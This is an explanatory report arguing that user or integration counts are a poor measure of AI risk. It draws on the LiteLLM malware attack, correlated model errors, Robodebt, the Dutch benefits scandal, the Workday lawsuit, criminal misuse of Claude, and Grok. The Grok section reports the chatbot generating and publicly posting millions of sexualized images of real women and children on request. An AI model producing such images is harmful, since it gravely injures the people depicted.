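LiteLLM is open-source software that connects applications to AI services. Programmers and automated systems install it from a public site, the Python Package Index (PyPI), 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). On March 24, 2026, attackers used PyPI to distribute versions of LiteLLM that contained malware.

The attack began in another shared component, the security scanner Trivy, which attackers had already compromised. LiteLLM's release process used Trivy, and the compromised scanner exposed a token that let its holder publish new versions of LiteLLM. The attackers published version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 at 10:52.

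FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, an analysis of PyPI's download records, explains that the malware in LiteLLM 1.82.7 ran only if a program loaded one particular part of the package, while the malware in 1.82.8 ran during installation. Both versions collected passwords, cloud account keys and other secrets and sent them to the attackers.

Many people could have installed the malware without having heard of LiteLLM. FutureSearch found 2,337 other packages on PyPI that depended on it, and 2,054 of them (88%) would have accepted the malicious versions automatically. This count leaves out packages that depend on those packages, so the true number was higher.

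A bug exposed the malware by making it launch endless copies of itself. The first user report reached PyPI 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and 12 more followed. PyPI blocked the malicious versions 1 hour and 12 minutes after the first report.

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads over about two and a half hours, while FutureSearch counted 46,996 over 46 minutes. That is about 780 and 1,020 downloads a minute, so they disagree mainly about how long the malware was available. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable, since PyPI runs the site and published its account later. Neither figure is a count of victims, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

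One victim was Mercor, a startup valued at $10 billion that recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. The breach exposed about four terabytes of its data, which may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people, according to The Next Web (2026). Those details come partly from the hackers' claims.

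According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attack did not affect customers who ran its official ready-made installation, because that installation uses fixed versions of its components. A company that automatically installed the newest version could therefore have received the malware while an equally heavy user with fixed versions did not. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations automatically took the newest version.

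A regulator counting the products built on each AI model would not have found this risk, because LiteLLM is not a model.

### When rivals share an algorithm

A shared model can do harm even when it doesn't fail. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, by analogy with a region that plants a single crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) asked whether a more accurate shared algorithm could make decisions worse overall.

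In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own committee or buy a ranking from a vendor that sells both firms the same one. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest candidate still available on its list. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the committees and that both firms would rationally choose, even though they would hire better people if both used committees.

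This example uses the Mallows model, one of the ranking models they considered. In this model, each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm, and the factor is 0.5 for the committees and 0.46 for the algorithm. The committees then rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

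| | Firm uses its own committee | Firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Rival uses its own committee | 6.21 | 6.38 |
| Rival uses the algorithm | 6.14 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both buy it and get 6.18, less than the 6.21 they would have got if both had kept their committees. When both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the next name on a list its rival has already picked from, whereas a separate committee would have given it a fresh opinion.

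The loss is only about half a percent, and it disappears if the algorithm is much better than the committees. With a factor of 0.40 instead of 0.46, both firms would get about 6.35 by sharing the algorithm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which calculates the worst possible loss in a related hiring model, concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. The theorem is a good reason not to assume that the most accurate algorithm is best for everyone, but it gives little reason to expect large losses.

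### Ten employers

Applicants can lose much more than firms do. Suppose a million qualified people each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10% of them. The employers might make these mistakes independently, or all use one model and reject the same people. In an intermediate case, every employer rejects the same 5% of applicants, and each independently rejects about 5.3% of the others.

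| Employers' mistakes | Wrongful rejections | People rejected at least once | People rejected by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1,000,000 | About 651,000 | Practically nobody |
| About half shared | 1,000,000 | About 447,000 | 50,000 |
| Identical | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Suppose ten employers use AI systems that each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If the systems' mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten employers reject the same qualified person is 0.1 to the power of ten, or one in 10 billion. If the mistakes are identical, the chance is one in ten. The harm rate per decision is 10% in both cases, so a regulator could not tell from the number of integrations or the error rate whether the mistakes were independent or identical.

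*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects that rejection by one firm need not mean rejection by all. If firms that share an algorithm have jobs to fill and hire one after another, the top candidates leave the pool and later firms hire people ranked lower. With 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people end up without work whether or not the firms share an algorithm.

The objection is strong for jobs that employers must fill, but weaker where firms screen people against a fixed standard. A bank that declines a loan applicant doesn't have to lend the money to someone else, so if every bank uses the same score and cutoff, the same people get no loan anywhere. Even in hiring, a shared algorithm may leave the same ten people jobless year after year, while separate judgments would spread the rejections among more people.

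*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) tested this on real applicants whom algorithms from the vendor pymetrics had screened for multiple employers. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because independent decisions would produce the same rate if each position rejected about 72% of applicants. But the researchers found that the actual outcomes differed systematically from what independent decisions would produce.

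Some of this exclusion depended on where people applied. Many real applicants got no recommendation for any position they sought, but a simulation found that every applicant would have been recommended by at least one pymetrics model if they had applied everywhere. When the researchers simulated people applying to more places, though not everywhere, some still got no recommendation.

### Different models, same mistakes

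Employers might avoid rejecting the same applicants by choosing different models, but only if those models make different mistakes. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) tested this by comparing three competing commercial systems on each of 11 datasets. The systems recognized emotions, speech or the sentiment of text.

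On one set of spoken commands, Microsoft's system had an error rate of roughly 22%, IBM's 26% and Google's 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of the recordings. They failed together on 12.9%, nearly five times as many. Shared failures exceeded the rate expected by chance in all 11 datasets.

Some of those recordings may have been hard to understand. Toups and colleagues chose not to adjust for difficulty, because an example that is hard for one kind of system may be easy for another. They report that people had no trouble labeling the emotion-recognition images that all three systems got wrong.

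Improvements to one system also did little for the people whom every system had failed. When a company improved its product, only about 10% of the newly correct answers were on cases that both competitors had also got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected. Amazon's sentiment system corrected 303 errors on one dataset between 2020 and 2021, and at least one competitor had got each of those cases right.

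Large language models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly.

| Test | Models | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

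Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Later models also share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A company that asks several models for a second opinion may therefore get the same wrong answer several times.

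Agreement between models on multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the problem, since a tempting wrong option can fool people too. Kim and colleagues therefore also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms used randomly chosen language models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had picked interviewees at random, 0.3% would have got none.

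Random choice is a strange standard for judging a job market, though. Twenty firms that ranked applicants perfectly for the same job would interview the same quarter and reject the other 75%. The 20% figure means the models agreed much more often than they would by chance but still disagreed a lot. It doesn't measure how many of the excluded applicants deserved an interview.

### Replaceability and criticality

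A count of integrations shows how many products a failure could reach, but not how easily they could switch to another model or how an outage would affect people. The EU's AI Act, for example, treats 10,000 registered business users as a sign that a model has a high impact, whatever those businesses use it for.

Suppose one model is built into the tools that 5,000 online shops use to write product descriptions. If it fails, each shop loses $100 an hour and takes half an hour to switch to another model, for a total loss of $250,000. Another model is built into the systems that 40 hospitals use to schedule operations. If it fails, each hospital loses $50,000 an hour and takes 12 hours to switch, for a total loss of $24 million. The shop model has 125 times as many integrations, but the hospital model's failure causes 96 times the loss.

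In July 2024, for example, the security company CrowdStrike caused a shared failure by sending a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers, which crashed and often could not restart. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed procedures and some emergency call centers lost service.

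The share of machines affected was a poor guide to the damage because large organizations that run essential services are much more likely than households to buy this kind of security software. These organizations also couldn't quickly switch to a rival's product, because they couldn't install it on computers that wouldn't start. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than 90 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand over the following days.

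Two failures in November 2026 show a similar contrast. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that a Microsoft outage interrupted email and other workplace tools around the world. A separate malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network halted departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. The aviation network surely has far fewer direct users than Microsoft's email, but airlines have no alternative to it. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

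A backup AI provider helps only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the main one. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. OpenAI traced its first problem to a routing error that lasted about half an hour, and Anthropic's outage ended at 9:16 a.m. Pacific Time, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). A company that used Claude as its backup for ChatGPT could have lost both that morning.

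Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common, but that it is unusual for all three services to go down at once. No public information confirms a common cause. But SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, apologized to its "impacted compute partners" after a failure at its computing center in Memphis, so other organizations evidently depended on that site. Counting each model's integrations separately would miss this kind of dependence.

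Software like LiteLLM lets a program switch to another company's model with a small change, but thousands of companies then depend on LiteLLM instead of a particular model.

A regulator could learn much of this by asking the companies that run important services how long each service could continue without its AI model and what the backup shares with the original. The answers would be estimates, and might be too optimistic. A planned switch to the backup for a few hours would test the answers.

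### The case for sharing

Wide use also has benefits, since popular systems have more users to report faults and more money to fix them. After the attack, LiteLLM hired Google's security firm Mandiant to investigate, paused releases and built a new release process with stronger checks, a response that a hobbyist who maintains a package with 200 users could hardly match.

People also notice problems sooner in more popular packages. Assuming a steady download rate, the malicious LiteLLM versions had about 62,000 downloads before the first report and another 56,000 while PyPI responded. If a package ten times as popular also needed 62,000 downloads before somebody noticed, the first report would arrive after about eight minutes instead of 79. But if PyPI still took 72 minutes to respond, there would be another 560,000 downloads before it did.

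Ten times the reach would lead to about five times as many malicious downloads in total, an exponent of roughly 0.7 in the earlier power curve. So popularity makes each user safer but still increases the total damage, unless the response also gets faster. The first report of a related attack on telnyx, a less popular package, took 1 hour and 45 minutes. That fits this reasoning, but two cases can't establish it.

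Many small systems can also make more mistakes in total than one shared system. Suppose the ten employers replaced their separate models, which each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants, with one shared model that wrongly rejects 5%. For the million applicants, wrongful rejections would fall from 1 million to 500,000. But 50,000 people would be rejected by all ten employers, compared with practically nobody before.

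Which outcome is better depends on how much worse it is to be shut out completely. Toups and colleagues argue that the step from no acceptances to one matters much more than the step from one to two. If being shut out does as much additional harm as ten ordinary rejections, the two arrangements in this example are equally bad, and if it does more, the ten less accurate models are better.

Human judgment is not always diverse, so it is a useful comparison for AI monoculture. In a test on images of skin disease, Toups and colleagues found that dermatologists' successes and failures overlapped even more than those of the AI models. However, the models were more likely to succeed or fail together on images of darker skin, while the dermatologists' agreement was about the same for all skin tones.

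Some applicants may even gain when employers share a model. In the job market that Kim and colleagues simulated, people who found work got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model, because favored applicants could choose among several offers. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made applicants about seven times as likely to find a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when all firms used the same model.

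Wide use is much more likely to expose crashes and malware than bias. A rejected applicant usually sees only their own rejection, and an employer doesn't see its competitors' decisions, so a product with a million users may draw no useful complaints. To find such a fault, a regulator could send the same few hundred test résumés through the hiring products that many employers use and check whether the same qualified candidates fail every time.

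## Systems with few users that decide about many people

When a recruiter uses software to rank job applicants, the recruiter is the direct user and the applicants are affected people, who usually never open the software themselves. Officials and employees also use software to decide about other people's benefits, loans and insurance. In all these cases, the number of users reflects the size of an organization's staff, which has little to do with how many people the decisions affect.

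Staff size used to limit how many decisions an agency could make. An official who spends an hour on each case can decide roughly 1,700 a year, so an agency that wants ten times as many decisions has to hire ten times as many officials. With software, the number of decisions can grow while the number of users stays the same or falls.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a program, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. The department had long compared the income people reported with tax records. It found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, but its staff could investigate only the 20,000 or so that looked most serious, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by Australia's acting Commonwealth Ombudsman. After automating much of the work, the department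 expected to make 783,000 interventions in 2016–17, about 39 times the number its staff could investigate before.

Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave totals for longer periods. The software divided each total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported.

Suppose a man is unemployed and on benefits for half a year, then earns A$26,000 in the other half. The software uses his annual tax record to average his income to A$1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights in which he truthfully reported no income. If his benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the software calculates an overpayment of A$500 for each of those fortnights, and he gets a bill for A$6,500 that he doesn't owe.

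In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a Federal Court of Australia judge wrote that this flaw should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials, because many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work. According to the court's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,070 each. It recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. In 2026 the court approved up to A$475 million in further compensation, some of it for people who developed a psychiatric illness after a death to which a Robodebt contributed.

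Welfare recipients had some contact with the system, because the department sent them letters asking them to confirm or correct their income online. If they didn't respond, or left gaps, the software filled in averaged figures. A count of direct users would have included people who logged in and entered their payslips but missed those who never received the letter, whose debts were probably the most likely to rest on averaging alone.

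### What the software did and what people did

People made most of the decisions that caused the harm. In late 2014, government lawyers advised that averaging might not comply with the welfare law. The proposal that went to Cabinet left out averaging and the legal doubts, and falsely stated that how officials assessed income would not change. The department also stopped using its powers to get records from employers, so people had to find payslips that were sometimes years old. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), concluded that the program's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017, but the government continued it for almost three more years.

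The department's rollout gives a rough idea of how much the software added. From July 2015 it applied the new approach by hand and investigated 100,000 discrepancies, about five times the old yearly number. It planned to investigate nearly eight times as many with the automated version. Without automation, the unlawful policy would therefore still have harmed many people, but probably far fewer. The commission called the removal of human involvement "a key factor in the harm it did", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

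None of this required AI. A lawyer quoted by IDM noted that Robodebt was technically not an AI system, and an office worker could have done its central calculation in a spreadsheet.

Inspectors can also find a dangerous system and still be misled about it. The Ombudsman's office examined the program in 2017 and was satisfied that its debts were accurate, given the information the department had. The Royal Commission later found that deception involving the Department of Social Services had helped to produce the office's report.

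### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013, the Dutch tax authority introduced a model that scored parents' childcare benefit claims for risk. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model learned from past cases and passed the highest-scoring claims to an official, who wasn't told why a claim had scored so highly. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

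The worst damage came from a rule that the tax authority applied after a check, as a high score alone did not cost a family anything. Parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs had to repay the whole benefit. A parent who had received €12,000 and could not document a €200 payment could owe all €12,000. Officials also labeled many parents deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which prevented them from repaying in affordable installments. The highest administrative court accepted the repayment rule until October 2019.

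A parliamentary inquiry, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), criticized the Dutch tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The government has since recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims. That total doesn't show how many cases began with a high score from the model, because officials also chose families without it. In the best-known case, a fraud team investigating one childcare agency stopped the benefits of about 300 families.

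Of the three factors in the earlier formula (exposure, harm rate and severity), Robodebt's software mainly increased exposure. The Dutch model mainly affected whose claims officials checked, and the repayment rule made each mistake severe. To judge how dangerous the Dutch model was, a regulator would have had to read the benefits law as well as test the software.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to receive and sort job applications. Derek Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use it and was turned down every time. He sued Workday in 2023, and the case now centers on whether its screening tools put applicants aged 40 and over at a disadvantage. Workday denies that its tools discriminate.

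In May 2025, a federal court in California allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which lets people with a similar complaint join a single lawsuit. Workday stated in its filings that "1.1 billion applications were rejected" using its tools during the relevant period, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). The company says more than 11,000 organizations use its products. That is roughly 100,000 rejected applications per customer, or more if many customers don't use the software for hiring.

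The 1.1 billion figure counts rejected applications, not people or harms. Employers reject most applicants for any job, however they sort them. Workday also says that customers can switch off or ignore its AI features, so the total probably includes many rejections in which AI played no part. The total represents 110 million people if the average applicant sent ten of these applications, or 11 million if the average was 100. But even a rare fault would matter at this scale. If the tools had wrongly marked down one in every thousand of the rejected applications, 1.1 million applications would have been affected.

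Applicants had until March 7, 2026, to join the lawsuit against Workday, according to Wiggins Childs' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers. In June, the judge declined to dismiss claims under California law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In July, the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can sue under federal age discrimination law over practices that disadvantage one group, even unintentionally (disparate impact). No court has decided whether Workday's hiring tools discriminated.

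Outsiders would struggle to count the employers involved. In a *Notice of Tentative Ruling*, a judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that disclosing Workday's customer list could harm the company and proposed that applicants enter the employers' names themselves. An applicant may not know which of those employers used Workday, let alone which had switched on its AI features.

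The number of users has not affected whether Workday can be liable. In 2024, the judge allowed the argument that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed it part of the hiring process. Workday objected that its tools could affect applicants differently at different employers. The court replied that the applicants shared one injury, being "denied the right to compete on equal footing with other candidates".

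### Rules based on use

The EU's AI Act classifies many systems as high-risk based on their purpose. Annex III of the Act lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment, policing, migration and essential services. The list includes systems that filter job applications and systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. A provider can argue that a listed system is exempt because it poses no significant risk, for example if it performs only a narrow procedural task, but systems that profile people are never exempt. The Dutch model would almost certainly have been high-risk under these rules, as would hiring software that ranks applicants in the EU.

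Under Article 7, the European Commission can add a use in one of these areas if its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Act gives 11 criteria for this judgment. One is reach, meaning how widely people use the system or are likely to use it. Others include the intensity of the harm, the number of people it could affect, whether those people can realistically opt out, the imbalance of power between them and the system's operator, and how easily a bad outcome can be reversed. Robodebt would have looked very dangerous by most of these criteria. Recipients could not opt out, many depended on the agency for their living, and it took years of litigation to settle their claims.

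The AI Act might not have covered Robodebt, because it applies only to AI systems and its preamble excludes software that simply carries out rules written by people. A law limited to AI would be more likely to cover the system behind the Dutch childcare scandal, even though Robodebt affected roughly ten times as many people as the Dutch government has recognized as victims of that scandal. The Royal Commission's recommendations would avoid this gap because they apply to automated government decisions of any kind. They include a clear way for people to seek review, published rules and algorithms, and a body with the power to audit automated decisions.

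Few of the EU's duties for high-risk systems apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Type of system | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and benefits | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) |
| AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
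| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030, or earlier if their design changes significantly |

Other high-risk systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A welfare agency that installs a scoring program in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years before the main duties apply.

Rules based on use also depend on someone knowing how people use a system. A manager who pastes 50 résumés into ChatGPT and asks for the best five is using it in much the same way as the hiring uses in Annex III, but a regulator is unlikely to find out. Specialized products are easier to find because their makers advertise what the products do.

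### Counting affected persons instead

A defender of reach could reply that regulators should count everyone a system affects instead of everyone who uses it. This would correct the most obvious error. Robodebt's reach would rise from one government department to 433,000 people, and Workday's from 11,000 organizations to many millions of applicants.

The count would still be a poor guide to which systems have done harm. For example, more than 1,000 Australian jobseekers wrongly lost their payments because officials had not updated their processes and automated systems after a change in the law, according to Brookes in *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*. The Ombudsman said the effect on vulnerable people may have been "catastrophic".

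| Case | Organizations using the system | People or decisions counted | Official finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | More than 11,000 | 1.1 billion rejected applications | None so far |
| Robodebt | 1 | About 433,000 people | Unlawful debts |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 1 | More than 40,000 parents | Unlawful discrimination by nationality |
| Australian jobseeker payments | 2 | More than 1,000 people | Unlawful cancellations |

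Workday has the largest count but is the only case without an official finding of wrongdoing, which a lawsuit may yet change. Its count is higher partly because it includes every rejection, while the others include only people whom the authorities wronged.

The threshold would also have to be far lower than the ones now in use. The EU's threshold of 45 million users is about a tenth of its population. During Robodebt, a tenth of Australia's population was about 2.5 million, nearly six times the number of people with unlawful debts under the scheme.

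Robodebt also shows how much the number of people affected depends on the definition of "affected", even when a government has complete records. About 381,000 people lost money, and 433,000 received unlawful demands. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. About 648,000 people belonged to the class action in 2021, including some whose debts officials had worked out from payslips. Each year the welfare department sent the tax office a file on everyone who had received a welfare payment, so counting everyone whose records the software compared would give a number in the millions.

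Röttger and colleagues excluded indirect exposure from their measure of a model's reach because nearly every internet user would count. They defined indirect exposure very broadly, including people who see AI-generated pictures in advertisements and people whose email passes through a spam filter. Under that definition, a spam filter and a benefits system both make automated decisions, so benefits claimants are not distinguished from billions of email users.

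The exclusion makes sense because they wanted to identify harm that arises only when a model is widely used. They point out that other parts of the AI Act already regulate hiring, lending and criminal justice. They also leave out deployment in critical settings such as healthcare, which they describe as an alternative meaning of reach.

A narrower count could include only people subject to serious decisions that a system makes or strongly influences. EU data protection law already makes a similar distinction, with special rules for fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The count would include benefits claimants and job applicants, but not people who only have their email filtered for spam or see advertisements. But it couldn't replace the list in Annex III, because a regulator would first have to say which decisions are serious, and Annex III already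 does that.

Once a regulator has the list, the count can help it set priorities. Suppose it has 200 high-risk systems to supervise and enough staff to inspect 20. If one benefits program decides 1.5 million claims a year and another decides 15,000, the regulator should inspect the larger one first unless the smaller one's mistakes are about 100 times as frequent or as serious. Counting decisions would probably work better than counting people, because a faulty tool does more harm to an applicant it rejects 100 times than to one it rejects once.

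Workday's court filing shows that a vendor can add up decisions across all its customers. The AI Act will require public authorities to describe, before they first use most high-risk systems, how often they will use the systems and which groups of people the systems are likely to affect. Including the expected number of decisions in that description would take little extra work, since an agency needs that figure to plan its staffing.

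## Severe harm from few users or none

Counting decisions works for hiring and benefits because organizations keep records of them, but it doesn't work for deliberate misuse because attackers hide what they do. The misuse models described earlier therefore start from the number of attacks, not the number of users.

An AI system can make severe harm worse by helping people who already know how to attack or by teaching people who don't. Suppose 1,000 people want to break into hospital computers and ten of them know how. A system that teaches 40 more raises the number of capable attackers from ten to 50 while gaining only 40 users. If 100 million people then start using the same system to plan their holidays, the danger to hospitals stays the same.

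### One attacker, many victims

Anthropic (2025) reported in August that a single criminal used Claude Code, its programming agent, in a data theft and extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organizations in a month. The victims included health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions, and the ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, according to The Japan Times (2025). Anthropic also estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of one group's work in a separate espionage campaign that year.

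Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several involved one person or a small group:

| Attacker | Organizations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage operation | More than 20 targeted | More than 300,000 national identity records stolen from one North African agency |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 targeted | Personal data stolen from an education company and a Southeast Asian government agency |
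| Affiliate of an extortion collective | One software company breached | Data stolen from about 200 of its customers |
| Russian-speaking criminal operation | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days | No access to the unreleased Claude model it wanted |
| One French-speaking activist | European parties, news media and think tanks | About 140,000 records stolen, including people's political opinions |

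Not every attack succeeds, so the number of organizations targeted overstates the number of victims. But the software company's case shows how one breach can harm many organizations without the attacker having to break into each one.

User counts can leave out these attackers. The French-speaking activist worked for a month with access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. The activist therefore added nothing to Anthropic's count of API customers.

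Known attackers are also a tiny share of users. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Even if Claude had only 10 million users, that would be fewer than one banned account per 12,000 users. The true share could be higher because Anthropic can ban only the attackers it notices, or lower because one person can open several accounts.

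Anthropic chose its 2026 cases because they were the most notable, so they are evidence of how much damage one user can do but not of how often it happens. They are also weak evidence of how much harm AI added. Anthropic judges that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people a year earlier, but it has no comparison group of similar attackers who lacked AI. Extortion gangs were already stealing customer data on a large scale before they had AI agents.

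The harm can extend beyond stolen data. According to TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic also found six cases in which people used Claude to write software for conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one involving a cell in Yemen.

### Sexualized images on X

Fake sexual images of real people allow a comparison of the same kind of harm at very different levels of reach. In late December 2025, people began asking Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly.

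Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, concluded that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualized images of women. For this *New York Times* analysis, they used one AI model to find pictures of women among 525,000 images that Grok had posted and another to judge whether the pictures were sexual, then checked a selection by hand.

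The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which researches online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. It classified 12,995 of them as sexualized and identified 101 of those as showing children. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, scaling up to all 4.6 million gives about 3 million sexualized images, including more than 23,000 of children.

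The figure for children is based on only 101 images, so sampling error alone means the true number could be from about 19,000 to 28,000. Any mistakes in classifying the images would widen that range. CCDH also didn't examine the requests behind the images, so its total includes some that Grok generated from text alone, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* pointed out. The *Times* figure is safer, but both are in the millions.

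Reach alone can't explain the surge. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before it, so its output rose about 14-fold, while X's traffic surely rose by much less. Interest jumped on December 31, when Elon Musk, who controls X, shared an image Grok had made of him in a bikini. Millions of people already had access to a tool that would undress strangers in images on request, and Musk's post drew their attention to it.

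The company ended most of the abuse on X without losing its audience. It limited image creation to paying users on about January 8, and within a week said it would stop Grok's account from editing images to put real people in revealing clothes. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), people still posted more than 33,000 such requests in February and more than 15,000 in March, but Grok appeared to have stopped complying. But Conger and colleagues found that Grok's separate app and website still let people make sexual images in private.

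By January 22, governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun investigations. Some countries, notably Malaysia, blocked Grok and lifted some of the bans after the company added safeguards, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026). Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation on January 12 and was still publishing updates on it in October.

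The European Commission was also still investigating X in December. EU law requires X, because of its size, to assess its own risks every year, but Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X's three reports never mentioned Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the last quarter of that year.

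### The small sites that do the same thing

"Nudify" websites let a user upload a photograph of a clothed person and get back a fake nude for as little as $1. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, found 181 sites that turn photographs of real people into sexualized images. Together they averaged 40.1 million visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. The largest had about 9 million and the others averaged roughly 170,000 each, though the same person may have visited several sites.

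Other estimates vary with the list of sites and the unit:

| Source | Period | What it counted | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | October 2025 | Visits to ten of the top sites | More than 10 million |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | December 2025 to February 2026 | Visits to the ten largest sites, monthly average | About 54 million |
| NewsIreland.EU | October 2026 | Visits to ten leading sites | More than 38 million |

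The figures come from Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, and NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), which reported an analysis by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. They don't show whether traffic rose or fell, because the researchers used different lists. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, for instance, included face-swapping tools and image editors that lack safeguards. Visits also don't measure how many images these sites produce, which nobody knows.

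Small sites can do serious harm to each victim. A fake nude of a teenager can do lasting damage even if only 30 of her classmates see it. Australia's online safety regulator warned the provider of three nudify services that had only about 100,000 Australian visits a month, according to Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators*. The services had still featured in high-profile abuse cases, and the provider withdrew them from Australia.

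For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. Only eight, all women, had manipulated images still online. Many of the others appeared in leftover search results or on pages that advertised nudify tools beside their biographies. The researchers conclude that the EU's strongest duties cover only the largest platforms, while most of this harm is on small sites, often based abroad.

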